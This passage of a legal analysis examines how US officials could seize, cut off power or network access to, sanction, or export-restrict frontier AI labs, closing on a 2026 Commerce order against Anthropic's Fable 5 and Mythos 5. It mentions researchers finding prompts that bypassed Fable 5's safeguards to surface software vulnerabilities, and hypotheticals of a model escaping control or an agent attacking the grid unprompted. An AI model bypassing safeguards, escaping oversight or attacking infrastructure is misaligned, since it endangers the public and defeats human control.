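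Officials could send the order to Amazon instead. But an order for computing time would be an order for a service, and if Amazon supplied it, officials would have no ground for taking the building. They could ask for the model only if Amazon had a copy it was able to supply, and Amazon's contract with the lab might forbid it from doing so. Unlike the DPA, Section 18 does not shield companies from liability for obeying an order.

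### Weights, source code and trade secrets

If the government lawfully took possession of a data center with a lab's model weights on its servers, it could argue that the power to operate a facility includes using what is already in it, just as possession of a steel mill includes using its furnaces. This is a reasonable argument for running the model on site to fill the government's order.

Copying the weights and taking them elsewhere is harder to justify. Section 18 provides for rental, which suggests that the company eventually gets its property back. The government can return a building, but once other agencies have copies of the weights, the lab can't regain the exclusive control that made them valuable. Truman's order covered the steel companies' "plants, facilities, and other property", whereas section 18 does not mention other property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*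 (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property. A lab could therefore argue that the copying was a separate taking that the seizure of its building did not authorize.

The same argument would apply to source code and records of past experiments, which might be on different machines from the weights. The weights might also be encrypted. Section 18 has no clause requiring a company to hand over passwords or encryption keys, although a judge might order the company to do so if the government could not otherwise operate the facility. How far possession of a site extends to the information stored there is an open question.

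Section 18 also lets the government operate a facility only to produce the articles or materials it requires. If officials thought a model was too dangerous to run, they could not use the section to seize the data center and switch it off. Doing so might not stop the model anyway, since the lab could have a copy of the weights elsewhere.

### Whether staff would have to stay

Taking possession of a lab's building does not allow the government to make its researchers keep working. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act keeps in force the laws on employees' health, safety, security and employment standards. The Act also provides for the draft, but the government's general authority to draft people under it ended in 1973, so drafting researchers would require a new law. Even during the Second World War, in 1941 and 1942, officials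 could not get compulsory national service seriously considered, according to a history of the war program on ibiblio.

The government has sometimes been able to stop workers from striking. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld contempt penalties against a union whose members stopped work while the government held the coal mines. The government had seized the mines under the Smith-Connally Act, which expired the same year. The decision concerned an organized strike and did not establish that an individual employee had to stay in the job.

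Losing employees could hurt an AI lab more than a steel mill. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for several years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that much of a lab's success comes from unwritten knowledge held by a few people. These people can leave easily because California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many are already rich enough to quit. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, three or four senior researchers resign within a month after the government forces the lab to change a model. Work slows, customers leave, and the government is left controlling a company that has fallen behind.

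His scenario is a thought experiment, and a government that promised more money and computing power might keep more of the staff than he expects. The risk also depends on what officials want, because running an existing model takes far fewer people than developing the next one. A government that needed a particular model for a few months could manage with a small team, though jhallard estimates that the model would no longer be among the best within about three months.

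### What the company would still own

Even a successful seizure under section 18 would leave the company in existence. Its shareholders would keep their shares, and its board would still control whatever the government had not taken. The company would keep its bank accounts, patents and contracts. Under Truman's order, the steel companies could keep paying dividends, and Sawyer was to return the mills once the government no longer needed them.

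This matters for a lab because it relies on contracts for much of what it needs. According to jhallard, labs have agreed to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars of computing power. Taking a lab's own data center would not give the government the lab's contracts with Microsoft or Amazon. If the lab ran out of money and stopped paying, the cloud company could cut it off, and officials would have to negotiate a new contract or find other machines. To take the company itself, the government would have to buy shares from willing owners or persuade Congress to authorize a compulsory purchase.

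## Controlling communications networks and electricity supply in an emergency

A data center needs a network connection and a great deal of electricity. Federal emergency law covers both, so an administration that could not lawfully take possession of a lab's facilities might try to cut off their network access or electricity instead. Its main power over communications comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606), which is unrelated to section 706 of the DPA. Its main emergency powers over electricity come from sections 202(c) and 215A of the Federal Power Act.

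### What section 706 allows

The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* is headed "War powers of President", but one of its powers does not require a war or the threat of one.

| Subsection | What must exist first | What the President can do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Give essential defense messages priority with any carrier |
| (b) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Use the armed forces to stop people from obstructing communications by force or threats |
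| (c) | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | Suspend or amend federal rules on devices that emit radio waves; close radio stations and some navigation devices, or put them under a department's control |
| (d) | A proclamation of war or threat of war involving the United States | Suspend or amend federal rules on wire facilities; close the facilities or put them under a department's control |

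The priority power in subsection (a) would probably be of little use against a lab. It applies to carriers, which in this act means companies that carry messages for the public, such as telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has repeatedly tried to treat internet providers as carriers, but a federal appeals court rejected its latest attempt in January 2025. Matthew Conaty warns in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law) that a President could still use the clause to degrade online platforms he disliked, or slow the data centers behind them. The President could use it only during a war, though the act does not define "war".

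Subsection (c) is easier to invoke because any national emergency is enough. The President can close radio stations, but he can close other devices only if they are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress added that language in 1951 to deny an enemy useful signals. Servers don't meet that test, because the faint radio noise they emit is useless for navigation. For devices that don't meet it, the President can only change the FCC's rules, and only in ways the FCC could lawfully change them itself. Some writers think subsection (c) covers almost every electronic device, since nearly all of them emit some electromagnetic radiation. *Building Cyber Walls* (West 2021) rejects the idea that this amounts to a power to shut down the internet, and the wording of the law supports West's view.

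Fiber-optic cables come under subsection (d), so the government would need at least a threat of war to close them. A declared emergency over AI or cyberattacks would not be enough. The act leaves "threat of war" undefined too, and a court might accept the President's judgment. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), a case over the takeover of telephone lines during the First World War, the Supreme Court treated an alleged abuse of the President's discretion as beyond judicial power. Control under subsection (d) can last until six months after the war or threat ends. The act lets Congress set an earlier date by concurrent resolution, but the President does not sign those, so this provision is probably invalid under *Chadha*.

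If a department uses or controls a company's network, the President must determine just compensation and ask Congress to appropriate it. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The compensation clause does not mention closure, so a company that the President shut down would have to seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

### The dispute over an internet shutdown

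The president's power over radio predates the Communications Act of 1934. Woodrow Wilson used the Radio Act of 1912 to put all US radio stations under the Navy during the First World War, according to Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* Congress also let Wilson take over telephone and telegraph systems, but that authority had lapsed by the time Congress considered adding a power over wire communications to the 1934 act. Congress added that power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. Franklin Roosevelt had already issued an order on control of radio stations and message priority, which Harry Truman revoked in 1947. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes section 706 as "rarely (if ever) invoked", which is fair for recent decades but not for the Second World War.

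In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill to let the President order emergency measures against a major cyberattack. Critics said it would give him an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that he already had a broader one. Their fact sheet, *Myth v Reality* (2011), described section 706 as "nearly unchecked authority" over wire communications. In a statement published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Lieberman said a little more cautiously that the President could "arguably" shut down much of the country's communications. Lawfare recounts that Philip Reitinger, a Homeland Security official, also cited section 706 when he testified that existing laws addressed such emergencies. According to the ACLU, the administration declined to name any other law it was relying on.

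The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs concluded in its report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), that the President could "shut a network down". But the committee was unsure whether he could do something less drastic, such as blocking one pattern of malicious traffic or making a power company protect its computers. The bill would have authorized limited measures for 30 days at a time and required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days.

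Egypt's government cut off internet access in January 2011. The three senators condemned the shutdown (eWeek, *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'*, 2011) and then introduced a version of their bill that expressly prohibited one in the United States. Collins said the new language made the prohibition "crystal clear" (Horbrook, *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'*, 2011). The bill did not pass, so neither the ban nor the limited powers became law.

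The sponsors had a reason to describe the existing power as broad, because that made their bill look like a limit on it. West finds no sign that Congress as a whole shared their view. She also argues that the internet fits better in the category of electronic communications, which other federal laws treat separately from wire communications. That argument seems weak for a physical cable, which carries signals between two points whether the signals encode a telephone call or a web page. Section 706 probably lets a President close particular cables in a war, but it is much less certain that it lets him close everything that connects to them.

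An older Department of Justice opinion might help officials who wanted a narrower measure than closing a network. The Department concluded that because the President could take over every radio station, he could instead control a single station to stop particular messages. If courts applied the same reasoning to wire communications, officials could order a network company to block one lab's traffic and leave its other customers connected.

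### Which parts of an AI service the wire power covers

Subsection (d) applies to any "facility or station for wire communication". The *Communications Act 1934* defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition also covers facilities and services "incidental to such transmission", like receiving and forwarding messages. No court seems to have applied this definition to an AI service, but some parts of an AI service fit it much better than others.

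| Part of the service | What it does | Whether the wire power covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber link | Carries data to and from the data center | Almost certainly |
| Cloud network | Routes data among customers and data centers | Probably, for cables and routers |
| Data center | Stores data and performs computation | Probably only its networking equipment |
| Model | Produces answers from stored numbers | Probably not |

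A cloud company's network would probably not be exempt from section 706 just because it is private. The act's definition does not require a facility to serve the public, and a federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.202.1 Policies* describes section 706 as covering telecommunications facilities "public or private". The company would have a stronger argument that the power covers its cables and routers but not the computing it sells.

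To close a whole data center, the government might argue that its accelerators are also communicating by wire. Thousands of them exchange signals over cables during a training run, which literally fits the definition. But so does an office network that connects a computer to a printer, and a court would probably doubt that Congress in 1942 gave the President power over every building with such a network. The definition covers facilities that are incidental to transmission, but a data center's main work is computation, and it transmits these signals only to support that work.

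The model is an even weaker candidate because it generates the answer, and other equipment sends it to the user. A model does not seem to become a telegraph station when its answers travel by cable, just as a newspaper does not become one when its reporters send in their stories by wire.

### What cutting a lab's connection would stop

If the President closed the fiber links to a data center with 100,000 accelerators, customers could no longer reach the models running there, and staff elsewhere could no longer operate the machines remotely. The lab also couldn't bring in new data through those links or combine the accelerators with others at a distant site.

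If the training data were already in the building and staff could work on site, a training run there might continue for weeks without an outside connection. Copies of the lab's existing models could also keep serving customers from other companies' data centers, including those abroad. Closing every link to those data centers would disconnect many customers who had nothing to do with the lab.

A lab with a little warning could also move its weights before the closure. A model with 10¹² parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up two terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer in about 160 seconds at full speed. If the lab later switched to a satellite connection, officials could close its transmitter under subsection (c). This would be legally easier than closing a cable, because subsection (c) requires only a national emergency.

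Officials have used other methods against harmful computer systems. West describes how the FBI used court orders to take over servers involved in the DNSChanger malware infection, while internet providers voluntarily helped cut off infected computers. This avoided any dispute over section 706 but took many months.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Cutting the electricity would stop even a training run that could continue without its cables. The main emergency power over the grid is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, enacted in 1935. It lets the Energy Department order companies to connect facilities and to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit power. The department can use it during a war, or when the Secretary of Energy determines that an electricity shortage or another cause has created an emergency. The President does not have to declare a national emergency first.

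The department can act without notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the department can renew it any number of times. A company that obeys an order is legally protected for doing so, even if a court later sets the order aside.

The Energy Department used to issue such orders about once every two years. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 between 1977 and 2024, all for short-term crises such as hurricanes and extreme heat. It counts 61 in the two years before the article appeared. Many of the recent orders delay the retirement of old power plants. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) counts more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025. The plants include Centralia in Washington state, Craig Station in Colorado, and F.B. Culley and R.M. Schahfer in Indiana, according to Mondaq's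 *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*.

A court ruling on one of these orders limits the power. On 23 May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered its owner and the regional grid operator to keep it available for 90 days. State regulators and the grid operator had already approved the closure and the replacement power sources. On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court vacated the order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. It held that section 202(c) applies when inadequate supply threatens substantial harm and "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular", rather than by the states.

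The decision did not cancel the other orders, but it gave their challengers a strong precedent. Several petitions against them had been on hold until the court ruled. Benesch advised energy companies in November to watch how the department responded and how courts applied the decision elsewhere.

The ruling would make section 202(c) hard to use against a lab. An electricity shortage might justify sending power to hospitals instead of a data center, but a model can be dangerous when there is no shortage. The measures listed in section 202(c) also do not include disconnecting a customer, so officials would have to argue that an order to deliver scarce electricity to one place also allowed them to withhold it from another.

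### The January 2026 orders on backup generators

The Energy Department did aim some of its orders at data centers during Winter Storm Fern. On 22 January 2026, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026) announced, Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to be ready to use backup generators at data centers and other large sites. Three orders followed, each on the recipient's application:

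- The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01* (2026) covered most of Texas from 24 to 27 January.
- The department's *PJM Interconnection (PJM) Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) covered the grid centered on the mid-Atlantic states from 26 to 31 January.
- Its *Duke Energy Order No. 202-26-07* (2026) covered Duke's systems in the Carolinas from 26 to 30 January.

The orders let the grid operators direct data centers to run their generators as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid alert, when operators are cutting customers off or about to. Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026) reported that the Texas order exempted generators serving critical needs, including those at defense sites. A data center running models for the Pentagon might therefore have qualified for an exemption.

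Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, called the approach novel and wrote that the orders "could force" data centers onto diesel power. But according to Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power*, demand in Texas and the PJM region stayed below critical levels, so grid operators there never asked data centers to start their generators during the storm or just after it.

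Operators did not use this authority, and its purpose was to move data centers off the grid, not to stop their work. Suppose each of the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so the site uses 140 megawatts. If its generators supplied only 100 megawatts, the company would have to idle about 29,000 accelerators. It could cut off customers and continue its training run.

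### Grid-security orders under section 215A

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The President must first identify a grid security emergency in writing. This can be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that threatens critical parts of the electricity system. The Secretary of Energy can then order any emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the system's reliability. An order lasts up to 15 days, and renewing it requires a new written directive or determination from the President. No President appears to have declared such an emergency.

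Section 215A is broader than section 202(c) because it does not limit the Secretary to a list of measures and lets him send orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center that draws power from the high-voltage grid is arguably a user. If someone were using a model there to attack grid control systems, the Secretary could plausibly order the utility to disconnect the data center.

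That argument would be weaker if an AI agent attacked the grid without anyone telling it to. The section requires a "malicious act" when the attack is electronic, and a lab could argue that software has no malice. The government would reply that the wording concerns the kind of attack, whatever caused it. Any order would have to protect the grid, so the government could not issue one merely because the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

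The Secretary could also use the section to keep a lab running. It protects electricity infrastructure that serves sites the Secretary has designated as critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. The Secretary might designate a data center that hosts military AI systems, and could then order measures to maintain its supply during an attack.

### Why electricity is a poor way to direct a lab

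Officials can control a data center more directly through its electricity supply than through communications law. They can send the order to the utility, so they don't have to show that the building is a wire facility, and all the accelerators stop if the site loses power. But some data centers generate their own electricity, and an order to the utility would not affect a site that doesn't use the grid.

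The effects are also hard to confine to one lab. A cloud company's data center may host hospital records and bank systems as well as a lab's training run. If officials ordered a partial cut, the cloud company would decide which work to stop, unless officials had separate authority over its computing. The lab could resume its work later or move it to another site.

None of these powers would make a lab change its terms of use, hand over its weights or retrain a model. To switch off a particular model, officials would have to find every building where it was running and cut the power to each.

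## Blocking foreign transactions and access

Foreign-trade law lets officials bar a lab from dealing with particular foreign investors, customers, suppliers or employees, whereas cutting the power to a data center stops work for everyone who uses it. IEEPA, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, requires a declared emergency. The Commerce Department can act without one under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which it used in June 2026 for an order that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide.

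### What IEEPA lets the President do

The President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy whose source lies "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". He can then regulate or prohibit foreign-exchange dealings and any bank transfer that involves a foreign interest. He has wider powers over property under US jurisdiction in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". He can block the property, prohibit or cancel transactions in it, or "direct and compel" them. He can also demand records.

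Blocking freezes property without changing who owns it. If the President blocked a foreign fund's shares in an AI lab, the fund would keep the shares but could not sell them, vote them or collect dividends without a license from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most sanctions.

Congress added a power to confiscate property in October 2001. The President can use it only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. He can take only the property of foreigners who he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used the power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi government money. It would not let the government take an American lab's own property, even in a war.

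Two of IEEPA's exceptions matter for AI. The first bars the President from using the act to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, so a researcher in San Francisco could still email a friend in Paris during an emergency. A paid subscription to a model would be hard to fit into this exception. The second, known as the Berman Amendment, protects the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format, such as books, films and news feeds.

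Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a model and its answers are arguably informational materials. OFAC has long read the exception for such materials as covering only works that already exist at the time of the transaction. On that reading, the exception is more likely to protect a finished weights file than an answer the model generates after the customer pays, even though the weights are much more sensitive. The exception does not cover material under certain national security export controls, but no general control on weights is in force. The TikTok and WeChat cases tested both exceptions on apps but did not settle how they apply to AI models.

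IEEPA's penalties deter far more than the DPA's $10,000 fine. The civil maximum can be twice the value of the transaction, so a lab that sold $50 million of access to a blocked customer could owe $100 million, even if it broke the order by mistake. Criminal penalties require a willful violation.

### The foreign-interest test

A lab could challenge an IEEPA order on the ground that the threat is domestic. For example, if officials feared that a model might escape its developers' control, the danger would come from inside the United States. The government would probably describe the threat as foreign instead, perhaps as hackers abroad using American models. Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and courts rarely question how the government describes such threats.

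IEEPA's requirement of a foreign property interest is harder to avoid through careful drafting. When a lab in San Francisco sells a hospital in Ohio access to its model, neither party is foreign, and IEEPA ordinarily gives the President no power over the contract. It also does not let him order the lab to stop a training run on its own machines or retrain a model for American users.

Officials might try to use a foreign shareholder's stake to claim authority over the whole company. They could cite *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The charity was an American corporation and legally owned its money, but the court looked at who stood to benefit from that money, which the charity spent on people abroad. By analogy, a foreign investor entitled to a share of a lab's profits might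 have an interest in everything the lab owns.

The analogy seems weak for a small stake, because a shareholder owns shares in the company rather than its computers. In *Centrifugal Casting v. American Bank & Trust* (1992), the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals refused to let the government freeze a payment to an American manufacturer for a sale to Iraq, because Iraq had no property interest in the payment. OFAC's rule treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it. A lab can also weaken the government's case by buying out a foreign investor or ending a foreign contract, at a cost.

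### A lab with foreign investors, customers and suppliers

Suppose a California lab has sold 5 percent of its shares to a state fund in the United Arab Emirates, earns 30 percent of its revenue from European customers, and buys chips from suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. The President declares an emergency over hostile governments obtaining American AI through third countries, and finds that the fund, the customers, and the suppliers all present that risk.

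| Foreign link | What an order could freeze | What it could forbid | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf fund | Its shares and dividends | New investment, voting, and access to technical information | Records of what the fund has learned; arguably a sale of its stake |
| European customers | Their prepaid balances | New contracts and further use of the models | Customers' names and records of their use |
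| Asian suppliers | Payments due to them, and goods in the United States that they still own | Purchases and imports | Records of orders |

If the government froze the fund's stake, the lab would stay in business and the other 95 percent of its shares would be unaffected. The main harm to the lab would come the next time it needed money, because other foreign investors would worry that their stakes could be frozen too. The government could not take ownership of the frozen shares unless the confiscation clause applied.

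An order to cut off the European customers would cost the lab 30 percent of its revenue without affecting its American business. Officials could model it on OFAC's Russia sanctions, which already restrict some cloud-based services. The law's words "direct and compel" might even support an order to keep serving a particular foreign customer, though that would be an unusual use of a sanctions law.

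The President could use IEEPA to ban the suppliers' chips but, since the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, not to tax them. A ban would slow the lab's expansion but wouldn't affect the chips already in its racks, because a supplier normally has no property interest in a chip once the lab has received and paid for it. The President also couldn't use IEEPA to make a factory in Taiwan deliver chips.

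An order could also reach a lab through its foreign staff, who have an interest in their salaries and share options. Blocking these would in practice stop the lab from employing them. An order against every foreign researcher would be hard to justify as a response to hostile governments, but one naming people with ties to such a government would be easier to defend.

### Technology rules built on IEEPA

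In May 2019, Donald Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over the technology supply chain. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in communications and computing products from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Presidents renewed the emergency each year through 2025, and Harvard Law Review still treated the order as a possible source of authority in June 2026. The order could stop a lab from using Chinese networking equipment, but it is a poor basis for blocking foreign access to an American model because, as Harvard Law Review points out, it targets imports.

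A second Trump order, signed on 19 January 2021, required Commerce to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 and, under Joe Biden's since-revoked AI order, added a requirement to report foreigners who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office and appears not to have done so since, so it is not binding.

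The outbound-investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals involving models above 10²³ operations. In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into its own statute and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The existing rules apply until the Treasury replaces them. They limit where a lab can invest but not who can invest in the lab.

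### Export controls that need no emergency

ECRA lets Commerce require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and Commerce can refuse an application. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these licenses under the Export Administration Regulations. Some controls cover listed items, and others cover dangerous uses or users. According to Cremean (2026), ECRA expanded the government's jurisdiction over emerging and foundational technologies, and catch-all controls extend that jurisdiction overseas. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

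BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public comment and usually confidentially. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and they often precede public rules. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

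The first export control on model weights came in January 2025, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced only that it would not enforce it. The formal repeal came in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), removed the entry for weights from the control list.

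The November rule controls remote computing through the chips that provide it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the stated aim is to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For an Nvidia H100, that gives:

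1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, so 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

About 330 of the newer B200s would reach the same threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later takes on such customers. BIS can also impose the requirement by informing a particular party.

The rule would affect the California lab if it wanted to build a data center with its Gulf investor, because most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE now need a license. The lab's Asian suppliers face new limits too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes tighter rules for factories that make or package chips for designers that BIS has not approved or authorized.

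### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

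At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The stated risk was that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

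The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said the government had given only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. That is strong evidence that Fable 5 added little danger in this instance, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result.

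Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

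Anthropic made concessions in return. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. That sounds much like the preclearance that Trump's 2 June executive order had disclaimed, and HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the order's review process can be after such a letter.

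### Whether Commerce had the authority

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The models' reported cyber abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk. But the regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered users in Canada and Japan as well as China. Commerce could reply that an adversary can work through people anywhere, but it would still have to explain how a rule limited to certain countries supports a ban on all foreigners.

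The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The government must have identified the technologies under that section, which provides for an interagency process and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. His answer is more convincing for section 744.22(b), which has its own test, than for section 4817.

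Even with a valid finding, Commerce can control only an "export", and Anthropic's customers get answers to their prompts without receiving the model's weights. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In 2016 BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Its passage suggests many members thought Commerce lacked this power, though a later bill is weak evidence of what the 2018 act means.

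Commerce could argue that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters by analogy that the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct some of the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be an export, because technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That could justify controlling particular answers, but the letter covered the whole model and identified no controlled item that the model would help anyone build.

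Commerce's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself, and weakest for ordinary foreign subscribers. IEEPA would have covered remote services more naturally, but Trump would have needed an emergency that fit the threat, and Anthropic could have invoked the Berman Amendment. ECRA has no equivalent. The export regulations do exempt published software, but that defense seems doubtful for a model whose weights Anthropic has never released.

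No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore still use its untested legal theory against another lab.

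The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. A lab that had verified its users' citizenship in advance might have kept its American service running, but verifying the people who use a model through business customers would be difficult. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build models into internal tools that foreign employees and contractors also use, sometimes without knowing which model they are using. The lab would have to rely on each of those companies to check the citizenship of its own staff.

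## The TikTok and WeChat cases

In 2020 Donald Trump tried to use IEEPA to shut down the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat in the United States, but three federal courts stopped him. Congress later passed a statute against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it. After returning to office, Trump declined to enforce it for a year while he negotiated a sale.

### The three orders of August 2020

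On 6 August 2020, Trump signed one order against TikTok and another against WeChat. TikTok, a video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, had more than 100 million American users. WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, had about 19 million regular users in the United States, who used it for messages, news and payments. Trump relied on the emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology. In both orders, he argued that the Chinese government might obtain Americans' data through the app and might use the app for censorship and propaganda.

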